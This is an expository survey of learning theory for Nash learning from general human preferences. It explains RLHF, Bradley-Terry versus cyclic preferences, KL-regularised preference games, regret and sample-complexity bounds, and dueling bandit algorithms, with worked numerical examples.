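# Sample complexity and exploration in learning Nash policies from general preferences

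## Preference games and how learning in them is measured

Preference-based learning trains an AI system on comparisons. A person or another AI system picks the better of two outputs, and training shifts the system toward the kind of output that wins. Developers of large language models use a version of this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as a late stage of training. The standard method first fits a numerical score, the reward, to the comparisons and then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers.

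That recipe assumes that a score exists. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores fits all three preferences, and no answer is best. Game theory replaces the best answer with a policy, possibly a random one, that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) made such a policy the training target for language models. The theory is mostly about how many comparisons a learner needs to find one, which comparisons it should request, and whether this takes more data than learning from rewards.

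### Comparisons, scores and cycles

A policy, such as a language model, assigns to each prompt x a probability distribution over responses. The learner gets comparisons from a preference oracle, which *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines as a function P with values between 0 and 1. The learner submits a prompt x and two responses a and b, and sees only one random bit, which favours a with probability P(a beats b | x). The general preference model requires only that P(a beats b | x) and P(b beats a | x) add up to 1, so it allows cyclic preferences.

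The Bradley-Terry model is the special case behind most reward training. It posits a reward r(x, a) for each response and sets

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The odds that a is preferred to b are then e raised to the reward of a minus the reward of b, so the odds around any closed loop of responses multiply to 1.

Suppose a prompt has three responses with P(A beats B) = 0.9, P(B beats C) = 0.7 and P(C beats A) = 0.6. The odds are 9, 7/3 and 3/2. Their product is 31.5, but a Bradley-Terry model requires it to be 1, so no rewards reproduce these probabilities. If someone fits the model anyway, the result depends on which pairs the raters compared. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the fit ranks responses by total wins and puts A first. A policy that maximises this reward always answers A, which loses to C 60% of the time. If the data contain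 no A–B pairs, the model fits the other pairs perfectly but puts B first and predicts that B beats A 78% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Munos and colleagues point out that, in general, a reward model depends on the policy that generated the comparisons, whereas a pairwise preference model does not, given unlimited data and a flexible enough function.

Bradley-Terry takes less data to learn because it lets us infer some pairwise probabilities from others, but this inference can fail for general preferences. For a thousand responses, Bradley-Terry has 999 free reward differences, while a general preference model has 499,500 pairwise probabilities, none of which can be deduced from the others without further structure.

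Psychologists have argued for decades about whether individuals' preferences cycle, but a group's pooled preferences can cycle even if no member's do. Munos and colleagues describe three equally common types of rater. One prefers the second response to the first, another the first to the third, and another the third to the second, and each is indifferent about the remaining pairs. Pooling their preferences produces a cycle in which each preference holds with probability 2/3. The general model also allows cycles more extreme than any group of consistent rankers could produce, such as the A–B–C example. A strict ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three probabilities for such a group could sum to at most 2, whereas in the example they sum to 2.2.

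### The game between two policies

Let two policies answer the same prompt and ask the oracle which answer is better. The win rate P(π beats π′) is the probability that the answer from π comes out ahead, on average over prompts and over the random draws of both policies. Now treat the choice of a policy as a move in a two-player game. The first player picks π and receives P(π beats π′); the second picks π′ and receives the rest. Munos and colleagues look for the policy that solves

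max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

that is, the policy whose worst matchup is as good as possible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a solution. Either player can copy the other and tie, so the worst matchup of a solution comes out at exactly 1/2. This is the Nash policy. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, call it the von Neumann winner, and some authors say minimax winner.

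In the example, let the policy play A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. No response may win more than half the time against this mix, or a rival would simply play that response. And no response inside the mix may win less than half, because the mix as a whole ties with itself. Writing out each response's margin over one half gives

0.4b − 0.1c = 0 for A, −0.4a + 0.2c = 0 for B, 0.1a − 0.2b = 0 for C.

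So a = 2b and c = 4b, and the Nash policy plays A, B and C with weights 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. Each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets only half the weight of C even though it has the most total wins, and B, which has the fewest, is still played one time in seven because it is the only response that beats C.

### Duality gap, regret and sample complexity

Two numbers measure how far a policy is from Nash. Its one-sided suboptimality is 1/2 minus its win rate against its hardest rival. Its duality gap is the highest win rate any rival gets against it minus its own lowest win rate against any rival. The hardest rival for "Always A" is C, against which it wins 0.4, so its duality gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

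| Policy | Hardest rival | Win rate against that rival | One-sided suboptimality | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Always B | A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Always C | B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One third each | A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2/7, 1/7, 4/7 | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is always twice the suboptimality, because one player's win is the other's loss. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity for the regularised game described below in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. The factor of two matters when comparing constants across papers, since some theorems bound the gap and others the suboptimality. The table also shows that a policy that randomises evenly is exactly as exploitable as one that always answers A.

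A learner that queries preferences as it learns produces one policy per round, and regret measures their total shortfall. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, define it as the sum over T rounds of each policy's one-sided suboptimality, so each round's policy is compared with the opponent it does worst against. Nan and colleagues also use a weaker definition, which compares the whole sequence with a single opponent chosen in hindsight.

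The two regrets can differ greatly when preferences cycle. Suppose a learner repeats a seven-round block in which it always plays A in two rounds, always C in four, and always B in one. Any fixed rival wins exactly half the time over the block, so the weaker regret is zero. The stronger regret is 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4 per block, so its total grows without bound. The learner has found the Nash policy only in the sense that the average of its policies is Nash, while each one is easy to beat. This is fine if the average can be deployed, but that is awkward for language models because it means storing all the past models and drawing one at random for each prompt.

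Either kind of regret bound yields a sample complexity, the number of comparisons that suffices for a policy within ε of Nash. Take the uniform mixture of the T policies. A rival facing the mixture must commit to one strategy against all of them, so the suboptimality of the mixture is at most the regret divided by T. It remains to find the T at which this ratio drops to ε:

- Regret of c√T gives c/√T ≤ ε, so T = c²/ε² rounds.
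- Regret of c·log T gives (c log T)/T ≤ ε, so T is about c/ε times a logarithm, as Wu and colleagues work out.

For c = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 rounds versus about 650. The number of rounds equals the number of comparisons only if the learner requests one comparison per round, which not every algorithm does.

### The KL-regularised game

In practice developers do not want the trained model to drift arbitrarily far from the reference policy, the model they started with. Ye and colleagues give a practical reason: a learned preference model is accurate only near the data it came from. So most of the recent theory adds a penalty. Write ref for the reference policy. The KL divergence KL(π ‖ ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/ref(y|x)) over responses y that π produces; it is zero when the two policies agree and large when π favours responses that the reference almost never gives. The payoff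 to the first player becomes

J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − β·KL(π ‖ ref) + β·KL(π′ ‖ ref).

Both players are penalised for moving away from the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Wu et al. and Ye et al. write 1/η for β, and Munos et al. write τ. Suboptimality, duality gap and regret are defined as before, with J in place of the win rate.

The unregularised game can have many Nash policies. If two responses tie with each other and beat all others, any mix of the two is a Nash policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, because the penalty makes each player's best reply unique. Ye and colleagues show that both players use the same policy π⋆ at this equilibrium, and the value is 1/2 because J(π, π) = 1/2 for every π.

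The equilibrium has a useful form, which takes only a few lines to derive. Hold the opponent at π⋆. The first player then faces an ordinary reward problem in which the reward of a response y is its win rate against π⋆, with a KL penalty on top. Let q(y|x) be ref(y|x)·exp(P(y beats π⋆ | x)/β), divided by the sum Z(x) of that expression over all responses. Substituting q into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ q), plus a term that the first player cannot affect. This is largest when π = q. At equilibrium the best reply to π⋆ is π⋆ itself, so

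π⋆(y | x) = ref(y | x) · exp(P(y beats π⋆ | x)/β) / Z(x).

Each response's probability under π⋆ is its reference probability multiplied by exp(win rate/β), then normalised. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^(1/β) relative to the reference. Because π⋆ appears on both sides of the equation, it can't be read off directly. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues started with a guess for π⋆, computed the right-hand side, and substituted the result back in until it stopped changing.

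In the A–B–C example with a uniform reference, the equilibrium weights at β = 1 are 0.366, 0.308 and 0.326, close to the reference. At β = 0.1 they are 0.434, 0.148 and 0.418. At β = 0.01 they are 0.306, 0.134 and 0.560, close to the raw Nash weights of 0.286, 0.143 and 0.571. The regularised equilibrium can still be beaten on raw win rate. At β = 1, "always A" wins against it 59% of the time, which does not count as a failure only because "always A" incurs a large penalty for being so far from uniform. At β = 0.1, the best opposing policy wins about 52% of the time.

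Under the Bradley-Terry model, the KL-regularised reward maximiser is proportional to ref·exp(r/β), while the game's Nash policy has a win rate in the exponent instead of the reward, so the two policies generally differ even when a true reward exists. Ye and colleagues point out that using the log-odds of winning as the payoff would split the game into two separate reward problems and remove this difference, but the literature has mostly kept the win rate, by their account for historical reasons.

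### Solving a known game and learning an unknown one

The example takes only a few lines of algebra when the three probabilities are known, but a learner with access only to the oracle has to estimate them first. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the Nash policy of the estimated game has a suboptimality of at most ε in the real one, so the obvious plan is to compare every pair often enough to reach that accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average of coin tosses, log(2M/δ)/(2ε²) comparisons per pair is enough for M pairs and a failure probability of δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, a single prompt takes about 2,900 comparisons in total for three responses and about 1.7 billion for a thousand.

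Much of the work on Nash training studies only how to compute the equilibrium when win rates are known. For example, Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the regularised equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, where T counts updates that use exact win rates. Nan and colleagues stress that this leaves out how the learner gets its data. When comparisons are expensive and the learner picks them, each update changes which responses get sampled, and so which parts of the game the learner finds out about. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, describe the same difficulty for interactive learning in general, using the example of a doctor who observes the effect of only the treatment given. Exploration addresses this difficulty by choosing some actions for the information they provide.

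Papers in this area also count different things under similar names, and it helps to keep the costs apart.

The first is the number of comparisons, or calls to the oracle. Comparisons are usually the scarce resource because people supply the answers. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained by RLHF, used only about 30,000 items of human feedback, while its underlying model was trained on internet-scale text.

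When a policy acts over many steps, as a robot or a game-playing program does, episodes are counted separately from comparisons. An episode is one complete run, and nobody has to label it. Wang and colleagues therefore use "sample complexity" for interactions with the environment and "query complexity" for calls to human evaluators, while papers on single-response games generally use "samples" to mean comparisons. The two counts can grow at different rates. For example, Wu and Sun's algorithm runs two policies in every round but requests a comparison only when its candidate reward models disagree enough about the outcome.

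Many theorems assume a minimax oracle, a subroutine that returns the exact Nash policy of any preference function. That policy is easy to compute for three responses, but for a language model the oracle is an idealisation. Ye and colleagues assume one in their theory and approximate it in their experiments. Wu and Sun point out that several earlier algorithms with good regret bounds are computationally intractable even in small environments with finitely many states and actions. The main algorithm of Nan and colleagues has the opposite problem. It avoids the minimax oracle but draws a batch of order t³ in round t, so its regret bound, which counts rounds, translates into a far larger number of comparisons.

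### Generalising beyond the pairs already compared

Nobody can compare every pair of responses, so a learner has to infer some win rates from others. The usual setup gives the learner a class 𝒫 of candidate preference functions, such as all those a given neural network can represent, and assumes that the true function is in 𝒫. The guarantees depend on this assumption, called realizability, which nobody can check for a real neural network and real raters. Most papers take 𝒫 to be finite for simplicity and extend their results to infinite classes by standard approximation arguments.

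Suppose realizability holds and the learner picks the candidate under which the observed answers are most probable. Wu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate's squared errors, summed over all comparisons so far, stay below log(|𝒫|/δ), where |𝒫| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the sum is below 17 whether the learner has made a thousand comparisons or a billion. The average squared error therefore shrinks as data accumulate, and the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

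But the bound covers only comparisons like the ones already made. Two candidates can agree on all of those and disagree completely about a new pair. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how often this can happen. A new query is independent of the earlier ones, at scale ε, if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier queries (the root of their summed squared differences is at most ε) but differ by at least ε on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which each is independent of those before it, using the same scale throughout, which can be no smaller than the target accuracy.

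A linear class shows why this number can be small. Suppose two features z₁ and z₂ describe each query, and the win rate is 1/2 + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ with θ₁ and θ₂ unknown. A query with features (1, 0) reveals θ₁, and one with features (0, 1) reveals θ₂. Together they determine the win rate of every other query, even if there are millions. At (1, 1), for example, it is 1/2 + θ₁ + θ₂. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) explains that the idea extends linear independence of vectors to functions that need not be linear and to approximate agreement. With d features the dimension is of order d·log(1/ε), according to *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025), where the logarithm comes from tolerating small errors. If the class has no structure, no query's win rate can be predicted from the others, and the dimension equals the number of possible queries,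 which is the upper limit that *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) gives for any finite set. The unrestricted A–B–C game is an example, because knowing the first two win rates exactly does not constrain the third, whereas under Bradley-Terry they would determine it.

Wu and colleagues use a variant that adds up the surprises where the original counts them. For the query z_t in round t, let U_t be the largest value, over pairs of candidates f and g, of

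|f(z_t) − g(z_t)| / √(λ + sum over earlier queries z_s of (f(z_s) − g(z_s))²),

with λ a small positive constant. The dimension d is the largest possible total of min(1, U_t²) over T rounds. This form leads quickly to a regret bound. The learner's error on query t is at most about U_t·√log(|𝒫|T/δ), so the squared errors over all rounds sum to roughly d·log(|𝒫|T/δ), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the errors themselves sum to at most about √(T·d·log(|𝒫|T/δ)). Hence the √T that appears in so many theorems.

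The sum in that argument includes only errors on comparisons the learner actually made. But its regret depends on how its policy performs against the opponent that does best against it, and the learner may never have compared its own answers with that opponent's. Exploration matters because an algorithm gets the √T bound only if it chooses queries so that the errors in the sum control its regret. The classical method is optimism, which evaluates uncertain options favorably so that the learner is more likely to try them.

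A learner with a fixed dataset has no such choice, so its guarantees depend on coverage. Coverage is measured by the largest ratio between the probability a policy gives to a response and the probability of that response in the data. For a pair of policies, Wu and colleagues use the largest product of the two ratios. Suppose raters in the running example saw 10,000 pairs, of which 9,600 were A against B, 200 were A against C and 200 were B against C. The standard error would be about 0.003 for P(A beats B) but 0.035 for P(C beats A). C makes up 2% of the responses shown but 57% of what the Nash policy plays, a ratio of 29. Games also require more coverage than reward problems, because the data must cover the Nash policy against every opponent that might deviate. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) calls this condition unilateral concentrability.

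For language models, the ratio is likely to be far larger than 29 because responses are long and small differences in the probability of each word multiply. Ye and colleagues cite an RLHF run in which the average ratio between the trained and the starting model exceeded e^25, or about 70 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between Google's seven-billion-parameter and two-billion-parameter Gemma chat models. They conclude that the coverage coefficient probably becomes extremely large in realistic training, which is a strong argument for collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

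## Dueling bandits, 2009 to 2025: learning a winner when preferences may cycle

Theorists solved the simplest version first, with one prompt and K fixed responses. They started from the multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees a noisy reward for that option only. In 2009 Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, replaced the reward with a duel in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. In their example, a company must choose among K ranking functions built into its new search engine. It can merge the results of two functions into one list and observe which function's results the user clicks. Every duel that involves a bad function shows a real user bad results, so regret matters as well as the final choice.

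### From a full ranking to a Condorcet winner

Yue and colleagues assumed that the options have a true ranking. The margin of a over b is P(a beats b) − 1/2. If a ranks above b and b above c, they required the margin of a over c to be at least as large as each of the other two margins and no larger than their sum. Bradley-Terry models meet both conditions. The A–B–C example doesn't satisfy their assumptions because it has no ranking.

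When the options can be ranked, a knockout procedure works. The Interleaved Filter algorithm keeps one option as champion and compares it with all the others in turn. It drops any challenger that is worse with high confidence. A challenger that is better with high confidence replaces the champion, which is then eliminated. Once one option remains, the learner duels it with itself, which adds no further regret. If Δ is the best option's margin over the runner-up, the better of the algorithm's two versions has expected regret of order (K/Δ)·log T, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Transitivity guarantees that the best option beats every other by at least Δ, which limits how long a worse option can remain champion.

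Later algorithms made weaker assumptions about preferences. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) allowed violations of the transitivity condition, although Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) note that it still required a ranking of the options. Much of the later work assumes only a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time, so the remaining options may cycle among themselves.

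Even the existence of a Condorcet winner is a strong assumption when K is large, because one option has to beat all K − 1 others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues tested this assumption in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) on random subsets drawn from 136 search-ranking functions, with simulated clicks from users who want general information on a broad topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew.

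One could instead target the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most other options. It always exists, though it may not be unique. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues achieved regret of order K·log T against it without restrictive assumptions. But a Copeland winner may still lose to another option more often than it wins. In the A–B–C example, all three responses are Copeland winners, and each loses to one of the others at least 60% of the time.

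Dudík and colleagues add a second objection, that duplicates change the winner. If an exact copy of A is added to the example, C becomes the only Copeland winner because it now beats two responses. Duplicates also change the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate. It is A in the original example, but adding two copies of C makes it B, which loses to A 90% of the time. This matters for learning because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically. A Nash policy avoids the problem by splitting its weight among the copies.

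### Sparring

Dudík and colleagues therefore proposed learning the Nash policy, which always exists, and called it the von Neumann winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only Nash policy is to play it every time.

To learn one, they used sparring, which Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) had suggested for dueling bandits in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*. Sparring runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other, without modifying either for the game. In each round, each copy picks a response and the oracle compares the two. The copy whose response wins receives reward 1, and the other receives 0.

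The bandit algorithm must be adversarial, meaning its guarantee holds even if the rewards change arbitrarily from round to round. The first copy's reward for playing A depends on how often the second copy plays C, which changes as the second copy learns. Algorithms that assume a fixed average reward for each option have no guarantee here. Adversarial algorithms such as Exp3 choose at random, always give every option some chance of being played, and are guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single option in hindsight.

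That promise is enough to find a Nash policy. Let x_t and y_t be the two copies' policies in round t, and suppose each copy's regret over T rounds is at most R. Then for every fixed response a,

sum of P(a beats y_t) − sum of P(x_t beats y_t) ≤ R,

sum of P(x_t beats y_t) − sum of P(x_t beats a) ≤ R.

The first line holds because the first copy could have played a throughout, and the second because the second copy could have. Adding them cancels the unknown middle term. Since P(x_t beats a) = 1 − P(a beats x_t), what remains is

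sum of [P(a beats y_t) + P(a beats x_t)] ≤ T + 2R.

The win rate of any a against an equal mixture of all 2T policies is the left-hand side divided by 2T, which is at most 1/2 + R/T. The mixture's one-sided suboptimality is therefore at most R/T.

The textbook bound on Exp3's expected regret is R = √(2KT·log K), so setting R/T = ε gives T = 2K·log K/ε² comparisons. This bound holds on average over runs of Exp3, against any rival fixed in advance. Dudík and colleagues prove a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, using a more cautious algorithm called Exp4.P. Its regret is at most 12√(KT·log(K/δ)) when rewards run from −1 to 1, or half that when measured in win rates. If we also account for the randomness of the duels, T must be about (6√K + 0.7)²·log(4K/δ)/ε².

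The table compares these with the earlier plan of estimating every pair to within ε. In all cases ε = 0.05, and δ = 0.05 where it applies.

| Method | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate every pair | 12 million | 1.7 billion |
| Sparring, Exp4.P, with probability 95% | 13 million | 164 million |
| Sparring, Exp3, on average over runs | 370,000 | 5.5 million |

With the constants that Dudík and colleagues state, sparring needs no fewer comparisons at K = 100 than estimating all 4,950 pairs. Its comparisons grow as K·log K rather than K²·log K, so its advantage is clear only at larger K. The constant 12 probably reflects a loose proof more than the algorithm's behaviour, and the Exp3 row is likely closer to what a user would see.

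Sparring avoids the extra factor of K because checking that a given policy is Nash requires only the win rate of each of the K responses against that policy, not the win rates of bad responses against each other. Sparring compares responses with whatever the opponent currently plays, so it measures roughly those K win rates while the candidate policy is still forming.

An ordinary bandit problem takes just as many rounds. When Exp3 runs on K options with rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward of its choices comes within R/T of the best option's. For ε = 0.05 and K = 100, the same formula gives about 370,000 rounds. Better algorithms remove the log K and reach K/ε², but sparring can use them too, so the logarithm disappears from both problems. By this measure, cycles don't increase the number of rounds needed in the worst case.

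The rate is also close to the best possible. Suppose one of K responses beats each of the others with probability 1/2 + Δ, and all the others tie. The learner needs about 1/Δ² comparisons involving a response to tell whether it is the winner, and hence about K/Δ² in total. If Δ is √(K/T), T rounds are barely enough to find the winner, and until then each round adds about Δ to the regret. The regret is therefore of order T·√(K/T) = √(KT). This hard case has a Condorcet winner and even satisfies the Bradley-Terry model, with one reward slightly above the rest. The √T lower bound therefore applies to learners that assume a reward as well as those that allow cycles, unless the problem changes in some other way, such as by adding a KL penalty.

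However, this applies to the average policy, because Dudík and colleagues use the weaker definition of regret, which is measured against a single rival chosen in hindsight.

### Prompts and policy classes

In real problems, the best response depends on a context, such as a search query or a prompt. Dudík and colleagues give the learner N policies, each a rule that maps contexts to responses. The learner looks for a mixture of these policies that none of them beats. In effect, each policy is one option in a huge dueling bandit.

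Sparring still works, with regret of order √(KT·log(N/δ)), where K is now the number of responses per context. N enters only through its logarithm because each duel gives information about every policy that would have picked either response. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. However, Exp4.P is impractical for large policy classes because it stores and updates a weight for each policy, and a class whose policies take 100 bits to describe has about 10³⁰ members.

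For such classes Dudík and colleagues assume a classification oracle, a subroutine that finds the policy with the lowest total cost on a list of contexts, given the cost of each response. Ordinary classifier training approximates this. Their method then has four steps:

1. For m rounds, compare two uniformly random responses to each context that arrives.
2. Code each outcome as +1 or −1 and multiply it by K², so that it is an unbiased estimate of that round's preferences.
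3. Average these estimates to predict how any policy in the class would fare against any other. With high probability, all N² predictions are accurate to within order K·√(log(N/δ)/m).
4. Solve the estimated game on the stored data, calling the oracle instead of listing the policies.

Two algorithms can do the last step. SparringFPL runs two copies of an algorithm that best-responds to the opponent's past play plus some random noise. ProjectedGD improves one player's strategy by gradient steps while the other plays a best reply. Both need K²·log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons up to a constant, a factor of K more than sparring, because uniformly random duels waste comparisons on bad responses. SparringFPL makes on the order of K⁶·log(N/δ)/ε⁴ oracle calls, and ProjectedGD makes on the order of K⁸/ε⁴. For K = 10 and ε = 0.1, K⁶/ε⁴ is already ten billion, so both algorithms are hard to run in practice even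 though they take polynomial time.

Regret is also higher. After m rounds of random duels, the learner commits to a policy whose error is about K·√(log(N/δ)/m) and incurs that error in each of the remaining T − m rounds. Choosing m to balance the regret from the two phases gives total regret of order T^(2/3). Dudík and colleagues defend random exploration as practical, since many industrial systems can't update their exploration while they run. They leave open whether an algorithm could be both efficient and optimal.

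Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, found an efficient algorithm by assuming realizability. They use the stronger kind of regret, measured against the best reply in each round, and call it best-response regret. It has to be computed for the learner's randomized policy rather than for the responses drawn from it, because in a cyclic game like A–B–C every single response loses to another.

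They first show how optimism works in a preference game, using a method from the literature on Markov games, which have many steps. For each pair, the learner keeps an estimated margin and a confidence width. It sets each player's optimistic payoff to that player's estimated margin plus the width. The two estimated margins cancel, so the two payoffs add up to twice the width. The learner draws its duel from a coarse correlated equilibrium of this optimistic game, a joint distribution over pairs of responses in which neither player would gain by switching to a fixed response. This bounds the regret of each round by the average confidence width of the pair it compares. Regret is therefore high only when the learner is uncertain about the pairs it compares, and comparing a pair shrinks its width, so the total regret is of order K√T, up to logarithms.

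That bound is worse in K than sparring's √(KT), but it applies to a quantity that is harder to bound. Saha and Krishnamurthy remark that sparring also achieves √(KT) in the best-response sense. The usual derivation does not show this, because it controls only the sum against one fixed rival.

Confidence widths for individual pairs are available only for simple classes, such as linear functions. For general classes, Saha and Krishnamurthy propose MinMaxDB, which needs only a regression method that predicts margins. On each context it predicts the margin of every response over every other, on a scale from −1 to 1, and finds a policy p such that every response i satisfies

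(predicted margin of i against p) + 2/(γ·p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ,

where γ is a tuning constant. They prove that such a p always exists, and a convex program finds it. The learner draws both responses independently from p, observes the winner and updates the regression.

Rearranging the condition shows that if response i is predicted to lose to p by a margin ℓ, then p(i) is at least 2/(5K + γℓ). The algorithm therefore gives a substantial share of the comparisons to responses that look competitive and a small but positive share to those that look hopeless.

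The same condition yields the regret bound. The true margin of i against p is the predicted margin plus the prediction errors in row i. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, an error d satisfies d ≤ (γ·p(i)/4)·d² + 1/(γ·p(i)). Averaged over opponents drawn from p, the first term is at most γ/4 times the expected squared error on the learner's next duel. The condition on p ensures that the second term plus the predicted margin is at most 5K/γ. Each round's regret is therefore at most 5K/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared error. If the regression method keeps the total squared error over T rounds below S, the best γ gives total regret of at most √(5KT·S). For F candidate functions, S is of order log F. Both responses come from the same policy, so the algorithm needs no separate exploring opponent.

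| Algorithm | Main assumption | Rival in the regret | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | Full ranking | The best response | (K/Δ)·log T |
| Sparring with Exp4.P | None | Best single policy in hindsight | √(KT·log N) |
| SparringFPL, ProjectedGD | Random contexts, classification oracle | Best single policy in hindsight | K^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·(log N)^(1/3) |
| MinMaxDB | Realizability, regression oracle | Best reply in each round | √(KT·log F) |

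The result in the last row requires realizability. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that without it, no algorithm can guarantee that best-response regret grows more slowly than T, although regret against a fixed policy class can still be controlled. They also explain why the usual efficient algorithms for contextual bandits don't work for dueling bandits. Those algorithms estimate the regret of every policy, including the bad ones, and collecting the data for that in a dueling problem would incur too much regret.

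MinMaxDB is still impractical for language models because its regret bound grows with K, the number of possible responses, and it has to predict a K-by-K matrix for every prompt. With no context or structure, log F is about K², so the bound is about √(K³T), which is K times worse than sparring's. With a linear model of d features, the bound is of order √(dKT·log(T/d)), which still grows with K.

### Easy games and mixed equilibria

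The √T lower bound relies on a game whose margins shrink as T grows. For a fixed game with a Condorcet winner, regret can grow like log T, as it does for Interleaved Filter when the options are ranked. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that plain sparring also achieves this rate, and identifies where it fails when the equilibrium is mixed.

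Both players run Tsallis-INF, an adversarial bandit algorithm. In each round it chooses the distribution that minimises the total estimated past loss plus a penalty for concentrating on few responses, whose influence fades over time. Its regret is at most a constant times Σ_t Σ_{i≠j} √(x_t(i)/t), where x_t(i) is the probability of choosing response i in round t, and j is any fixed response. In general this bound grows like √(KT) for K responses and T rounds.

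Suppose a Condorcet winner exists and let Δ_i be its margin over response i. A player who uses i loses at least Δ_i against the equilibrium opponent, so the players' combined regret is at least the sum of Δ_i·x_t(i). But √(x_t(i)/t) is at most a small multiple of Δ_i·x_t(i) plus a constant times 1/(Δ_i·t). The first part adds up to at most a fraction of the regret, so it can be moved to the other side of the inequality. The second part contributes order (log T)/Δ_i over the rounds. The regret is therefore of order (sum of 1/Δ_i)·log T, and Ito and colleagues prove that no reasonable algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it controls both players. In this case the players' current policies also converge to the winner, so they can be deployed without averaging over past policies.

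The argument fails when the equilibrium is mixed. Every response in the mix ties with the equilibrium, so its Δ_i is zero and playing it too often loses nothing against the equilibrium opponent. These responses therefore keep their √T terms. If the Nash policy uses s responses, the regret is of order √((s − 1)T) plus a logarithmic term for identifying the responses outside the mix. The square-root term is zero when s = 1 but remains for A–B–C, where s = 3.

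Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues had earlier obtained a regret bound of √(sT) plus a constant that depends on the game, assuming a unique Nash policy, in *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits* (2016). According to *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018), their algorithm also runs two bandit algorithms against each other, but it removes responses that the Nash policy probably does not play. Ito and colleagues drop both the uniqueness assumption and the elimination step.

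How much this helps depends on s, which is very small in search ranking. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference matrices from their ranking data and never found a Nash policy that used more than five functions. The great majority used one or three. At K = 100 and s = 3, the leading term falls by a factor of about 6 for regret and 33 for the number of comparisons. It is unclear whether Nash policies for language-model preferences are this sparse, and a KL penalty would remove the sparsity anyway, because the regularised equilibrium gives weight to every response that the reference policy can produce.

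A mixed equilibrium is also harder to identify from samples. With a Condorcet winner, a learner can discard any response that clearly loses to another, because the winner never loses on average. Verzelen (2026) exploits this by using the margins between all pairs, not only those involving the winner, and gives what appear to be the first lower bounds for identifying a Condorcet winner. When preferences cycle, a learner can't discard responses this way, because the Nash policy may include a response that clearly loses to another. B loses to A 90% of the time, yet the Nash policy plays B one time in seven.

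Preference cycles also require more precise estimates. If A instead beat C 60% of the time in the running example, A would be the Condorcet winner, and a majority vote over 150 comparisons of A and C would get that pair right with probability at least 95%. Once the learner had also established that A beats B, it would have the exact Nash policy and need no more data. In the original cyclic game, 150 comparisons leave a standard error of 0.04 on P(C beats A). If the learner estimates 0.64 instead of 0.60 and has the exact values of the other two probabilities, its computed mix loses to A about 52% of the time. The mix's weights depend continuously on the win rates, so making this error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

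Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, prove this for general two-player games with two actions each. If the equilibrium is pure, the number of samples stops growing once the learner can tell which entries of the payoff matrix are larger. If it is mixed, the number usually keeps growing as 1/ε². In one game, the first player wins 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise, so both players should randomise evenly. The paper compares this game with two variants, one with the first row raised by 6ε and the second lowered by 6ε, the other with the shifts reversed. No single pair of strategies is within ε of equilibrium in all three games, and telling them apart takes at least log(1/(30δ))/(36ε²) samples on average. Mixed equilibria that are nearly pure take fewer samples to learn, about 1/ε in one of the paper's examples.

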